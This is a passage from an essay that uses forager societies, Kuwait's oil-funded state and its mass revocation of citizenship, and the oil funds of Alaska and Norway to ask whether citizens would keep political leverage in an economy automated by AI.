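In an immediate-return society everyone had direct access to food. Some !Kung called themselves owners of a waterhole and the land around it, but in practice they could not turn away anyone who had a relative there and behaved politely. Newcomers got the same share as everyone else. In Emerson's terms, nobody could gain power by controlling food, because anyone could get it elsewhere. People still relied on each other. A !Kung hunter came home with nothing on three days out of four, and between kills he ate meat that other hunters brought back. But people relied on the camp as a whole, or on the next camp, so no particular person could set conditions.

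Every man also had weapons. A well-placed !Kung arrow carried enough poison to kill a person, or a large antelope within a day. The Hadza worried about being shot in their sleep or ambushed while hunting alone, and Woodburn notes that they had no effective protection against an ambush. Even the strongest man in camp therefore had reason to be careful about angering a weaker one.

People could also leave their camp, which usually held one or two dozen people. Every year about 13 per cent of the !Kung moved permanently to another camp, and another 35 per cent divided their time equally between two or three camps. Leaving was easy because nobody had a house, a field or a store to abandon, and everything a person owned weighed less than 25 pounds. A man who tried to give orders could soon find himself alone. The Hadza moved camp without a collective decision. A few men would announce that they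 were going, and the others often waited until the move began to decide whether to follow.

Lee reports in *Politics, sexual and non-sexual, in an egalitarian society* that he asked an old !Kung man named K"au whether his people had had chiefs before their cattle-keeping neighbours, the Tswana, arrived. K"au said they had not, because a Tswana chief's village stays in one place, whereas the !Kung are here today and somewhere else tomorrow: "How can we have a chief leading a life like that?"

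Each kind of access would have been much less useful without the other two. A farming family that grows its own food is still vulnerable to armed men if it has no comparable weapons and can't move its field. A man with weapons but nowhere to go has to fight or submit, and the right to leave does little for someone who would starve on the way.

### Ridicule, sharing and killing

People with these freedoms still differed in hunting skill, and among both the !Kung and the Hadza, a few men killed a large share of the big animals. People knew how to dry meat for storage, so such a man could have tried to gain power by feeding those who obeyed him. The group prevented this by denying the hunter any special claim on the animal and by making it shameful to boast.

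The !Kung regarded arrogance as worse than stinginess because they thought it was dangerous. They said of an arrogant man that "his pride will make him kill someone". A hunter named /Xashe told Lee how a man should report a kill without boasting. He sits with his head in his hands and says he saw nothing. When an older kinsman presses him, he admits that he may have scratched something's elbow, and the next day they go together to fetch the meat. When Lee asked another man whether the !Kung had headmen, he replied that of course they did: "each one of us is headman over himself". The !Kung did have leaders, often older people with long ties to the waterhole, but leaders could only persuade, and they lived in huts no larger than anyone else's.

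Hadza men spent much of their time gambling for metal-headed arrows, knives and beads, which kept valuable objects moving around the camp without leaving anyone in debt to a patron. A man could not stake his bow, his bird arrows or his leather bag. The Hadza said these were not valuable enough, but Woodburn points out that the rule also prevented men from gambling away their ability to feed and protect themselves.

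Boehm (1999), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, argues that ordinary members of such groups keep their independence through shared moral rules and by acting together against anyone who tries to dominate them. If this is right, foragers had to enforce equality, and mockery was only the mildest way of doing so. Some !Kung communities agreed to kill extremely aggressive men. Lee recorded 22 homicide victims in all and 25 killers, and all the killers were men. So access to weapons protected people from bullies but also made it easier for them to kill each other.

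The pressure to share was milder but constant. People pestered anyone who seemed to have more than he needed until he gave it away. An old man once asked Lee for a blanket, and Lee objected that he would only pass it on. The man answered that he had been giving all his life, and now that he was old he wanted something for himself. Kaplan cites the anthropologist Polly Wiessner, who found that the !Kung prized possessions such as shoes and watches but limited their work because others would claim any extra they produced. This weakens Sahlins's argument that they desired little. They may have worked short hours partly because the demands to share acted somewhat like a very high tax.

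Woodburn limited his claims about equality to adult men. !Kung women had at least as much access to food as men, and brought in about 56 per cent of it in fewer days. They could also leave, and it was usually the wife who ended a first marriage. But men had the hunting weapons. Of the 34 fights Lee counted between 1963 and 1969, 14 involved a man attacking a woman and one involved a woman attacking a man. Men did about two-thirds of the talking in mixed discussions, and parents typically married their daughters at 14 to 17 to men several years older. Lee still judged the sexes roughly equal overall. The comparison suggests that access to food and the freedom to leave gave women considerable influence, but did not protect them from violence as well as weapons protected men. It is only suggestive, because weapons were not the only difference between men's and women's lives.

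### What would not carry over to a machine economy

In the 1980s and 1990s some scholars disputed that free access to food made the !Kung equal. They argued that the !Kung had long been servants of cattle-keepers, and shared everything because they were all at the bottom of someone else's hierarchy. Lee replied with oral histories from !Kung elders, explorers' accounts and archaeological evidence that they had lived independently. The dispute matters less for Woodburn's argument than for Lee's, because Woodburn found the same pattern in six societies, including one in Malaysia. But foraging alone does not produce equality, and *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) criticizes earlier writers for treating equality as the universal result of foraging. Woodburn's account implies that foragers with storehouses and fish weirs would be less equal.

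The !Kung and the Hadza met none of the four conditions for a close precedent:

- They did not have material plenty, since people went hungry and many children died.
- Production needed nearly everyone's work. If most people had stopped foraging, most of the food would have stopped too.
- No ruler could use force without other people's obedience, because every man was armed and nobody had guards.
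- There were not millions of them. Lee (1979), in *The !Kung San*, studied a population of about 1,000.

Foragers show that people can have very little and still not depend on anyone in particular, if they can get what they need to live without asking someone who can refuse. Their example cannot show how people would live in an automated economy.

A payment from a government or a company could feed people far better than the Kalahari did, but it would not give them the same security, because whoever sends the money can reduce it or attach conditions. Nobody in a !Kung camp could stop the mongongo trees from bearing nuts. Even the !Kung lost some of this security after 1970, when the government of Botswana began to restrict hunting by law.

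An automated economy would also be an extreme case of delayed return. Mines, power stations and chip factories take years to build, and somebody has to guard them and decide who gets what they produce. The !Kung at Dobe faced a small version of this problem in the mid-1970s, when the government sponsored a well there and officials wanted to register it in a leader's name. The officials favoured a man who was good at dealing with outsiders. After long and contentious meetings, the residents chose a quiet man descended from the waterhole's senior owner. Lee expected that dealings with land boards and district councils would eventually bring more assertive leaders to prominence. Woodburn doubted that any other society could detach people from property as fully as simple hunter-gatherers do without becoming poorer.

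Leaving would be harder too. A !Kung family that walked to the next waterhole found the same nuts there. Someone who left a country that paid them an income from its machines would lose that income and need another country to admit and support them. Weapons like the !Kung's arrows would give people little leverage over a ruler with automated guards. Ridicule works on a man who has to eat with the people laughing at him, but the owner of a data centre may never meet the millions of people who rely on it. Small stateless communes could bring back some of that face-to-face pressure, though they would still need chips and metals from elsewhere. The closest equivalent to a mongongo grove would be machines that a household could own, power and repair by itself, but the household would also need land to put them on.

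## Gulf oil states that do not need their citizens' work

Most Kuwaiti families live more comfortably than any !Kung camp did, but they depend on a single payer, the government. It employs most Kuwaitis who have jobs and sells them cheap fuel, power and water. It pays for nearly all of this by exporting oil, which requires little work from citizens. The Gulf monarchies are therefore the closest real example of states that can support their citizens without needing much of their work. Since 2024, Kuwait has also shown how such a state can cut people off from that support.

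### Oil money, public jobs and foreign workers

In the financial year that ended in March 2025, Kuwait's government earned 19.4 billion dinars from oil, about 88 per cent of its revenue, according to Al Majalla's *Kuwait's budget deficit shrinks without public spending cuts*. (A dinar is worth a little over three dollars.) Taxes and fees brought in 606 million dinars, less than 3 per cent.

Kuwait's finances were much worse the following year. The finance ministry's final accounts, reported in Kuwait News' *المالية* (2026), show that oil revenue fell by 30 per cent to 13.6 billion dinars but still made up about 83 per cent of total revenue. The government spent 7.14 billion dinars more than it received, and salaries and subsidies took 81.5 per cent of its spending.

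Kuwait's budget for 2026–27 sets aside 15.8 billion dinars for wages and 3.96 billion for subsidies, including 1.77 billion for fuel and 964 million for education, The Times Kuwait reports. The wage bill comes to about 10,000 dinars, or 33,000 dollars, for every Kuwaiti citizen, children included, though some of it goes to foreign staff. Kuwait would need to sell oil at 90.5 dollars a barrel to balance its budget, but the budget is based on a price of 57, according to Arab News' *Kuwait forecasts 54.7% rise in fiscal deficit as oil revenues weaken*.

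A public job in Kuwait is partly a way of handing out oil money. The IMF (2026) advised Kuwait to cap public hiring and shrink the large gap between public and private pay. It also recommended a 5 per cent sales tax and higher prices for fuel, electricity and water. Kuwait's lack of a sales tax suggests that its government has not needed its citizens' taxes.

Only about 1.5 million of Kuwait's 4.5 million residents are citizens, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). Foreigners fill most private-sector jobs, including building, cleaning, driving and child care. They cannot vote, and their right to stay usually depends on an employer who sponsors them. Kuwait therefore still depends on human labour, but most of it comes from people with no political rights. Unlike the machines that would do their work in an automated economy,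 these workers can suffer, go on strike and be deported.

Gulf oil states do need some of their citizens' work. In April 2016, Kuwaiti oil workers went on strike for three days over planned pay cuts, and oil output fell by more than half on the first day. A strike by ministry clerks would have cost the state far less.

### Parliament and citizenship since 2024

Kuwait long had the strongest parliament in the Gulf. Its elected National Assembly could question ministers, and the constitution requires the assembly's approval for a new crown prince. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* describes how this made votes valuable to the ruling family. In the 1960s and 1970s Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, who wanted to be crown prince, had many Bedouins reclassified as "citizens by origin", the category that could run for office. The Bedouin share of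 voters rose from 21 per cent in 1963 to 45 per cent in 1975. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the rulers extended political rights again because they thought a broader parliament would bring legitimacy and foreign support in another crisis.

Emir Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, who took power in December 2023, reversed this. He dissolved the assembly in February 2024. Voters elected a new one in April. On 10 May, before it had met, he dissolved it and suspended several articles of the constitution.

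Kuwait's government had already begun revoking people's citizenship, starting with eleven people in March 2024, and the numbers grew rapidly from October. The Newsroom Initiative, an independent group that counts names in the official gazette, had counted 71,059 people by 15 April 2026, or 4.6 per cent of all citizens. The interior minister put the figure at close to 50,000 in August 2025. bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026) says the government stopped announcing regular totals in September 2025.

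These counts leave out most of the wives, children and grandchildren who held citizenship through someone listed. A Kuwaiti academic told New Lines Magazine that the total with dependents may be 250,000 to 300,000, which would be nearly a fifth of all citizens. Stockwood (2026), writing for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights in *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, gives the same range. This estimate is rough and less reliable than the gazette count.

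Kuwait has continued to revoke people's citizenship. Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026) reported at least 415 more cases in October, and Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported another 33 on 6 December.

Kuwait's government says it is revoking citizenship to correct fraud and illegal dual nationality, but New Lines Magazine found that most of those affected had obtained their citizenship legally. The largest group was women who had become Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men. The Newsroom Initiative estimates that 31,703 of them lost their citizenship in about eight weeks in the winter of 2024–25. Many had given up another nationality to become Kuwaiti and were left stateless. A decree of April 2026 classed nationality decisions as acts of sovereignty, which courts cannot review.

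Citizenship in Kuwait gives access to nearly everything the state provides. Stockwood reports that people without a valid identity document lose access to banking, schools, health care, jobs, pensions and social support. Benswait's *A Crisis of Statelessness* describes women whose employers moved them from permanent to casual contracts and whose pension payments were disrupted. One mother who spoke to New Lines Magazine, and who has a child with special needs, had been living on the state allowance for widows and housewives. When she lost her citizenship, she no longer knew how she would pay the rent.

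The government did let some of the wives keep their jobs and benefits. The interior minister said that women would get their privileges back only "if their security file is clean", and many who had agreed to speak to New Lines Magazine then withdrew. According to Benswait, Salwa Al-Sayed complained in public in March 2025. Police arrested her within a day and deported her to Egypt, by her account in shackles, without letting her say goodbye to her daughters. Her Kuwaiti bank accounts were frozen. Officials who can restore a pension can use that power to keep people quiet without arresting many of them.

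Private wealth did not protect people from losing their citizenship either. Al-Monitor says Gulf media named the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar as one of the people on the October list. The lists also include academics who criticized the government. One of them, Mohammed Al-Matar, wrote that his relatives lost property, jobs and livelihoods along with their citizenship, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents*.

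bne IntelliNews suggests that the government is short of money and wants fewer people to support. This may be part of the reason, but the campaign began two years before the war on Iran cut off Kuwait's oil exports. In the year when it grew fastest, the budget deficit was only about a seventh as large as the next year's. The emir's speeches, which promise to return Kuwait to its "native people", suggest that he mainly wants to decide who counts as Kuwaiti. Several people told New Lines Magazine that the real target was parliament, since Bedouins, who make up most naturalized Kuwaitis, had become the core of the opposition.

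When Iranian missiles began hitting Kuwait in February 2026, the government paused its weekly lists of people losing citizenship and softened its language. Days after the ceasefire, it took citizenship from more than 2,000 people. Perhaps the rulers treat citizens better when they need their loyalty. That would also fit what happened after the Iraqi invasion, but two episodes in one country are too few to establish it.

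Bahrain's king has used the same method on a smaller scale. He took citizenship from over 1,000 people between 2012 and 2020, according to Global Voices' *Deprivation of nationality in the Gulf* (2026), and in 2019 he gave it back to 551 of them after pressure from human rights organisations and the United Nations.

### Why a government that lives on oil can ignore its taxpayers

The economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the modern idea of a rentier state in a 1970 essay on Iran, *The Patterns and Problems of Economic Development in Rentier States*. He meant a country that regularly receives large rents from foreign governments, companies or individuals. Oil was his main example because its price depends so little on local work. A few thousand people can produce most of a country's export income, and they buy little from the rest of its economy. The government can therefore spend heavily without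 taxing anybody. Mahdavy worried mostly about development, and thought officials with easy money would put off building industries.

Hazem Beblawi, an Egyptian economist who later became prime minister, tightened the definition in *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987). He defined a rentier state as one where rents dominate the economy and come from abroad, only a few people help produce them while most share or spend them, and the government is the main recipient.

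For Beblawi, only rents from abroad make a country a rentier economy, however large its domestic rents are. Landlords who collect rent from farmers still depend on what the farmers grow, while oil money from Japan or Germany can support a country that produces almost nothing else. Beblawi also thought that rents weaken the link between work and reward, because people's income comes to depend on being a citizen or knowing an official.

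The political argument reverses the slogan "no taxation without representation." European and American taxpayers demanded representation in return for paying, and kings gave way because they needed the money. A ruler who collects no taxes does not need to make that bargain. In Emerson's terms, citizens depend on the state for salaries they could not match elsewhere, while the state depends very little on any particular citizen.

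Rentier theory does not explain the timing of the emir's decision to close Kuwait's parliament in 2024, because oil also paid for nearly everything during the decades when the assembly was strong. Oil let him close parliament without worrying that taxpayers would stop paying, but his reason for wanting to close it was something else.

### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

Political scientists have compared many countries to test whether oil causes autocracy, because one country is not enough evidence. Michael Ross started the modern debate with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. After controlling for income, religion, OECD membership and earlier levels of democracy, he found that countries that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies scored lower on a standard scale of democracy. This was true both in the Middle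 East and elsewhere. Exporters of other minerals were also less democratic, but exporters of farm products were not.

Ross considered three reasons why oil might hinder democracy. Governments with oil could keep taxes low and buy support, they could afford more police and soldiers, and their economies could grow without the education and industrial jobs that often come before democracy. He found some evidence for each.

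One weakness of such comparisons is that Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in its history, its neighbours and much else besides oil, and no researcher can measure every difference. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past. Using records that go back to the nineteenth century for some countries, they tested whether a country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They also tested whether resource producers democratized more slowly than neighbours without such wealth. Neither test showed that resources led to autocracy, and in some calculations countries became more democratic as resource income grew.

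Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's data and models but letting the effect of oil differ before and after about 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poor countries. Then governments nationalized the industry, as Kuwait did in 1975, and collected the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the earlier period, but that since about 1980 autocracies with a lot of oil have been much less likely to become democracies.

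Andersen and Ross's answer is the more convincing one because rentier theory gives a reason for dividing the data where they do. Oil should help a ruler only once the ruler gets the money. Without such a reason, a sceptic could object that researchers who may choose where to divide the data can often find a result somewhere. Their answer still covers only a few decades and a limited number of oil states.

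Anar Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2014) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied between regions. Ross's *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015) also concluded that there is now robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Ross had taken part in the dispute he was reviewing, so Ahmadov's result is more independent.

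The evidence that oil keeps autocrats in power is therefore stronger than the evidence that it destroys democracies. In a 2019 study, Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the usual example of a country that stayed democratic after finding oil.

None of this research can cleanly separate Ross's first two reasons, which are that a government with oil money can do without its citizens' taxes and that it can hire more police. Both would help the government survive, but they have different implications for a society with cheap machines.

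### How closely Kuwait matches the four conditions

Kuwait meets the first condition, material plenty, for most citizens but not for many of its foreign domestic workers. It partly meets the second. If most citizens went on strike, the ministries would close, but most of the oil would keep flowing as long as the oil workers did not join in. If foreign workers stopped too, Kuwait would run short of nearly everything except oil.

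Kuwait does not meet the third condition, because its rulers still need people to obey them. Police officers collected the identity papers, clerks drew up the lists, and ordinary Kuwaitis phoned a government hotline to report each other. If enough of them had refused, the campaign would have stalled. Kuwait has millions of residents, so it easily meets the fourth condition.

Kuwait's rulers also depend on customers abroad and a sea route to reach them. The war closed that route in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews. Owners of machines might not depend on foreigners in this way, because a state with its own robots, power stations and mines would be less vulnerable to a blockade.

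### The argument from oil to AI

Drago and Laine used oil states as the model for their "intelligence curse", in which governments stop investing in people. They point out that oil and advanced AI both need a lot of capital and tend to end up under the control of a few companies and governments. They think AI will be worse, because oil runs out, which gives oil states some reason to build other industries.

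Drago and Laine also suggest a way to tell whether the curse is taking hold. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022. Oil's share, by their estimate, is about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If the share from taxes on AI companies grew towards those levels, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that governments no longer needed their people's earnings.

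But some of these governments still provide for their people. Kuwait's spends four-fifths of its budget on salaries and subsidies. Drago and Laine themselves cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s and later had similar resource income per person, just over $8,000 a year. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109 over the same period, while a small circle around the president kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute much of the difference to whether rulers feared a revolt.

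So a ruler whose income does not depend on citizens can choose whether to be generous. This claim is weaker than Drago and Laine's, but the Gulf supports it better. Their stronger point is that a ruler who grants benefits under threat can withdraw them once the threat has passed. The Kuwaiti widow lost her allowance when the government stopped considering her Kuwaiti.

Kulveit and colleagues are less worried about hunger. They accept that a state could tax AI companies and feed everyone, but argue that it would have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". Kuwait fits this prediction fairly well. After May 2024, most citizens still had their salaries, but they had no parliament, and few dared to object in public. If AI replaced officials and police too, a government would not need the clerks and informers who made Kuwait's campaign possible.

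### What changes if citizens own the machines

Goldstein and Salib reply most directly in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), a defence of markets and democracy for the far future. They argue that Kulveit and colleagues have misapplied the theory of rentier states. Beblawi was writing about rent from abroad that the state collects from something it owns. If private citizens own the AI systems and the state taxes them, the state still depends on citizens. Owners could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production, and the government would lose revenue as it does in a strike today.

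Goldstein and Salib add that if machines took most people's jobs, nearly everybody would want the government to redistribute income so that they would not starve, and a leader who refused would lose the next election. People receiving that income would still be the main customers, so companies would still make what those people wanted. Some recipients would buy shares in AI companies, which would spread ownership further.

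They are right about what Beblawi wrote. But his distinction between rents from home and from abroad matters because domestic rent depends on people at home who produce something, as a landlord's rent depends on farmers. If machines did the farming, the landlord could collect rent without needing anyone, and a state that taxed the landlord could also do without the farmers, even though all its money came from inside the country. Full automation would therefore remove the reason for Beblawi's distinction, even if the definition stayed the same.

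The distinction is also less clear in practice. A country with a leading AI company may earn much of its revenue from customers abroad, as Kuwait does. The customers' own governments would then have less to tax.

The number of people who could cut off the state's revenue matters more than the border. Goldstein and Salib list four ways AI could be owned and say that democracy might work very differently in each. They do not work through the cases, but we can ask who could cut off the revenue in each one.

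| Who owns the AI | Who could cut off the state's revenue | What most citizens could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Nobody outside it | Votes and obedience |
| A few competing companies | The people who run them | Votes and obedience |
| Most of the population, each running their own systems | Large numbers of citizens acting together | Taxes, votes and obedience |
| The AI systems themselves | The AI systems | Votes and obedience |

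Ordinary people have the leverage that Goldstein and Salib describe only in the third row, and even there it depends on the kind of ownership. Someone who runs a machine at home can switch it off. If someone's pension is invested in an AI company, managers decide whether the company operates and whether it pays its taxes. Wide share ownership would give people income but not much power over the state. Shares are also distributed very unequally now, as Trammell and Patel's figures show.

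Goldstein and Salib think that narrow ownership of AI might not matter much in a democracy. They argue that if one private company owned all the AI, voters could take it over and share out the proceeds with little political difficulty, because its owners would have so few votes. This argument draws on selectorate theory, which explains what leaders do by how many supporters they need to stay in power. They say democracies have been able to keep high tax rates on top earners for the same reason.

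This is hard to reconcile with their earlier point that owners can influence the government by threatening to shut down production. If that is right, a single owner of all production can make the threat most effectively, including against voters who want to take the company away. By then the company's systems might be running the power grid, the tax office and part of the army. Voters would win if the police and the machines obeyed the government rather than the owner. A company with serious competitors would have a weaker threat, because the government could turn to one of them.

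If the voters do win, the government owns the AI, which puts the country in the first row of the table, the one closest to Kuwait. The officials in charge have all the revenue and don't need anyone's taxes. The outcome then depends on whether elections continue and whether leaders leave when they lose.

Goldstein and Salib point to Norway, where the state owns much of the oil and remains responsive to voters. The statistical evidence mildly supports them, since established democracies with oil have mostly stayed democratic. But people in those democracies also worked, paid income tax and served as soldiers, so their record is not evidence that votes alone would be enough to keep a government responsive. The evidence is more discouraging for the large part of the world's population that lives under authoritarian governments, because oil money has tended to keep such governments in place.

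Kuwait's government also took control of who can vote. The amended citizenship law allows only citizens by origin to vote or run for parliament, and it permanently classes the descendants of naturalized citizens as naturalized. After the 2016 elections, some members of parliament had proposed moving the power to revoke citizenship from politicians to the courts. A lobby called the Group of 80 campaigned against the proposal and defeated it, so the government still held that power when the emir closed parliament eight years later.

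## Alaska and Norway: two democracies that share oil wealth

Kuwait's emir could close parliament and keep paying salaries from oil money. In Alaska and Norway, elected legislatures decide how to use the oil money, and each government saves part of it in a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of assets the state owns on behalf of its people. Alaska pays residents some of its fund's earnings in cash every autumn, while Norway pays no dividend and spends its fund's expected return on public services.

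### How Alaska fills its fund and divides the income

Alaska's legislators quickly spent an early oil windfall of nearly $900 million. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to save part of the oil revenue that followed for later generations and to curb wasteful spending. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of Alaska's mineral royalties and similar mineral income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest this principal but can't spend it without another amendment. The fund's profits go into a separate account, the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend.

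The fund held $91.9 billion in June 2026, about four-fifths of it principal, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Board of Trustees Ethics, Audit & Cybersecurity Committee Meeting* (2026). In the year to June 2026, the fund received $535 million from minerals and made $10.1 billion on its investments, so it now depends much more on world share prices than on Alaskan oil.

The legislature's first dividend plan, in 1980, would have paid people more the longer they had lived in Alaska. The US Supreme Court struck it down because it treated newer residents unequally, and in 1982 every eligible resident received $1,000. Children, refugees and foreign permanent residents qualify after a year in the state, though people imprisoned for a felony in the previous year do not. Eligibility depends mainly on residence, whereas Kuwait ties benefits to citizenship, which officials can revoke.

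*Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Justice Winfree, 2017), a state supreme court ruling, explains how the law calculates the dividend. The state takes 21 per cent of the fund's net income over the last five financial years and divides half of that equally among everyone eligible. Dividends therefore get 10.5 per cent of five years' income, or a little over half of an average year's. Gains count only once the fund has sold the asset. Alaska followed this formula for more than thirty years, and the payment peaked at $2,072 in 2015.

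### The veto, the ruling and the 2018 rule

Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and left Alaska with large deficits. In May 2016 the legislature approved the full amount set by the dividend formula, as usual, an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut it to $695.65 million. Legislators could have overridden him with a three-quarters vote but never held one, and each eligible Alaskan got $1,022, about half of what they had expected. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called the cut "by far" his most difficult decision as governor but said it was necessary to preserve future dividends.

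A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to dedicate revenue to one purpose in advance, because its framers wanted legislators and the governor to weigh all spending needs against one another every year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for the fund and directed the fund's income to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". Wielechowski read those words as permission to dedicate the income to dividends, which would have made the payment automatic and put it beyond a governor's veto.

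The court rejected this in August 2017. It held that the exception covers money going into the fund, not money coming out, and it found almost no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 had meant anything broader. Dividends must therefore "compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". The formula remained in law, but politicians no longer had to follow it.

In 2018 the legislature set a rule for the total annual withdrawal. If legislators approve the transfer each year, 5 per cent of the fund's average value moves from the earnings reserve to the state treasury. The average covers the first five of the previous six financial years, which smooths out market swings. The transfer was $3.8 billion in the financial year 2026 and is $4.0 billion in 2027. It helps pay for dividends, schools and health care, but the 2018 law did not settle how to divide it among them. According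 to the Petersburg Pilot's *Permanent Fund could run out of spendable money in three years* (2023), the transfers, smaller dividends and cuts to services together let Alaska avoid a statewide income or sales tax.

Later generations have also lost out at times. Under state law, legislators are supposed to move some of the earnings into the principal each year to keep up with inflation. They moved nothing in seven of the twelve years from 2016 to 2027, and the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation puts the cumulative shortfall at $4.6 billion. That money is still in the fund, but a future legislature could spend it.

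### The 2026 dividend under the formula and under the budget

Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, and he asked for the formula amount again in 2026. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026) lists his request as $2,365.9 million. This is half of 21 per cent of five years' income, so the five-year total in his estimate must have been about $22.5 billion.

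| | Old formula | Budget passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fund's income over five years | $22.5 billion | not used |
| 21 per cent of that income | $4.73 billion | not used |
| Money for dividends | $2.37 billion | $674 million |
| Dividend per person | about $3,650 | $1,000 |
| Energy relief per person | none | $200 |
| Total for a family of four | about $14,600 | $4,800 |

The Juneau Independent reported that the House voted for a $1,500 dividend and the Senate for $1,000, and that six negotiators settled on $1,000 plus $200 of "energy relief". KSTK (2026), a local radio station, said the extra $200 was a way to share higher oil revenue. The war on Iran that cut off Kuwait's exports had raised the price of Alaska's oil.

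Dunleavy's figure was a forecast. In October, *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley, 2026) put the formula amount at roughly $3,900. The increase probably came from the fund's investments doing better than expected. Under the formula, the final year's income of $8.2 billion would alone have added about $1,300 to each person's dividend, more than the whole payment they received.

| Year | Payment | Year | Payment |
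|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | 2021 | $1,114 |
| 2016 | $1,022 | 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2018 | $1,600 | 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2019 | $1,606 | 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2020 | $992 | 2026 | $1,200 |

The 2025 payment was the smallest in the state's history after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) noted that legislators had approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. The payments in 2022 and 2024 fit this pattern, and 2026 fits it only because of the extra $200. But wars raised oil prices in 2022 and 2026, so legislators may simply have had more money to hand out.

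The formula dividend would have taken 59 per cent of the $4.0 billion transfer, while the dividend in the budget took 17 per cent. The fund pays for more than half of the state's general spending, so the state can pay a full dividend only by making large cuts, introducing new taxes or drawing on reserves. Dunleavy's budget would have run a deficit of $1.5 billion and used up more than half of the state's budget reserve.

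Keithley campaigns for full dividends and regards the cut as a tax on residents. He quotes Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, who called it "the most regressive tax ever proposed". The cut did take a larger share of income from poorer families. In 2026 a family of four received about $9,800 less than the formula would have paid, which is about a third of a year's earnings for a family on $30,000 and about 3 per cent for a family on $300,000. It is harder to say whether poorer families were worse off overall, because the money also paid for schools and health care that they use.

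### Effects on work and poverty

Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, used Alaska to test economists' long-standing worry that free money makes people stop working. Nearly everyone in Alaska got the dividend, so they compared the state with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states chosen to resemble the real one before 1982 in employment, age, sex, education and industry. For employment, the average combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. If the dividend had discouraged work, employment in the real Alaska should have fallen below employment in the synthetic one after 1982.

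Between 1982 and 2014, the share of Alaskans aged 16 and over with a job was 0.1 percentage points higher than the estimate for Alaska without the dividend. Jones and Marinescu also made 1,836 comparisons, most of them for states or years in which no dividend began, to see how large a gap could arise by chance. About 94 per cent of those gaps were larger than Alaska's. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, so a modest fall is still possible.

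Part-time work did increase. The share of Alaskans with part-time jobs was 1.8 points, or 17 per cent, higher than in the synthetic state, and married women accounted for much of the increase. This result is less secure, because it nearly disappeared when Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with Washington alone.

Studies of lottery winners suggest that payments of this size should have lowered employment by about 1.7 points. Jones and Marinescu think people spent their dividends in local businesses, which then hired more workers. From other research on local spending, they estimate that this spending would have raised employment by about 1.0 point. Employment fell in industries that sell to the rest of the country but not in local services, which fits their explanation. However, the synthetic state was a poor match for Alaska in both sectors.

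The average household received about $3,900 a year, which is too little to live on, so the study provides little evidence of what people would do if they could afford to quit. The result would also be different in an economy run by machines, because extra spending creates jobs only if businesses need people to serve the extra customers.

The evidence on poverty is more straightforward. Berman and a colleague, Random Reamey, found that census data missed some dividend income, so they added it back and calculated poverty rates with and without the dividend. In each year since 1990, the rate was 2.5 to 4 percentage points lower with the dividend, according to the University of Alaska Anchorage's *New report from ISER analyzes how PFDs reduce poverty in Alaska* (2017). The calculation assumes that people would have earned the same without the dividend, which is reasonable given what Jones and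 Marinescu found.

Poorer groups gained more. Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, estimates that the dividend cut poverty among rural Indigenous Alaskans from 28 per cent to under 22 per cent, and that up to 15 per cent of children would be poor without it, rather than 10 per cent. But the effect has weakened as payments have lost value. Berman (2018), in *Resource rents, universal basic income, and poverty among Alaska's Indigenous peoples*, found that the dividend reduced the number of rural Indigenous people in poverty by 46 per cent in 2000 but by only 22 per cent in 2011–15.

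### Norway spends the return and keeps the fund

When Norway found its first big oil field in 1969, its constitution was 155 years old, its governments had answered to parliament since 1884, and women had voted on the same terms as men since 1913. Voters could therefore remove their leaders before any oil money arrived, and Norwegians argued about how to license and tax the oil companies within institutions that already worked.

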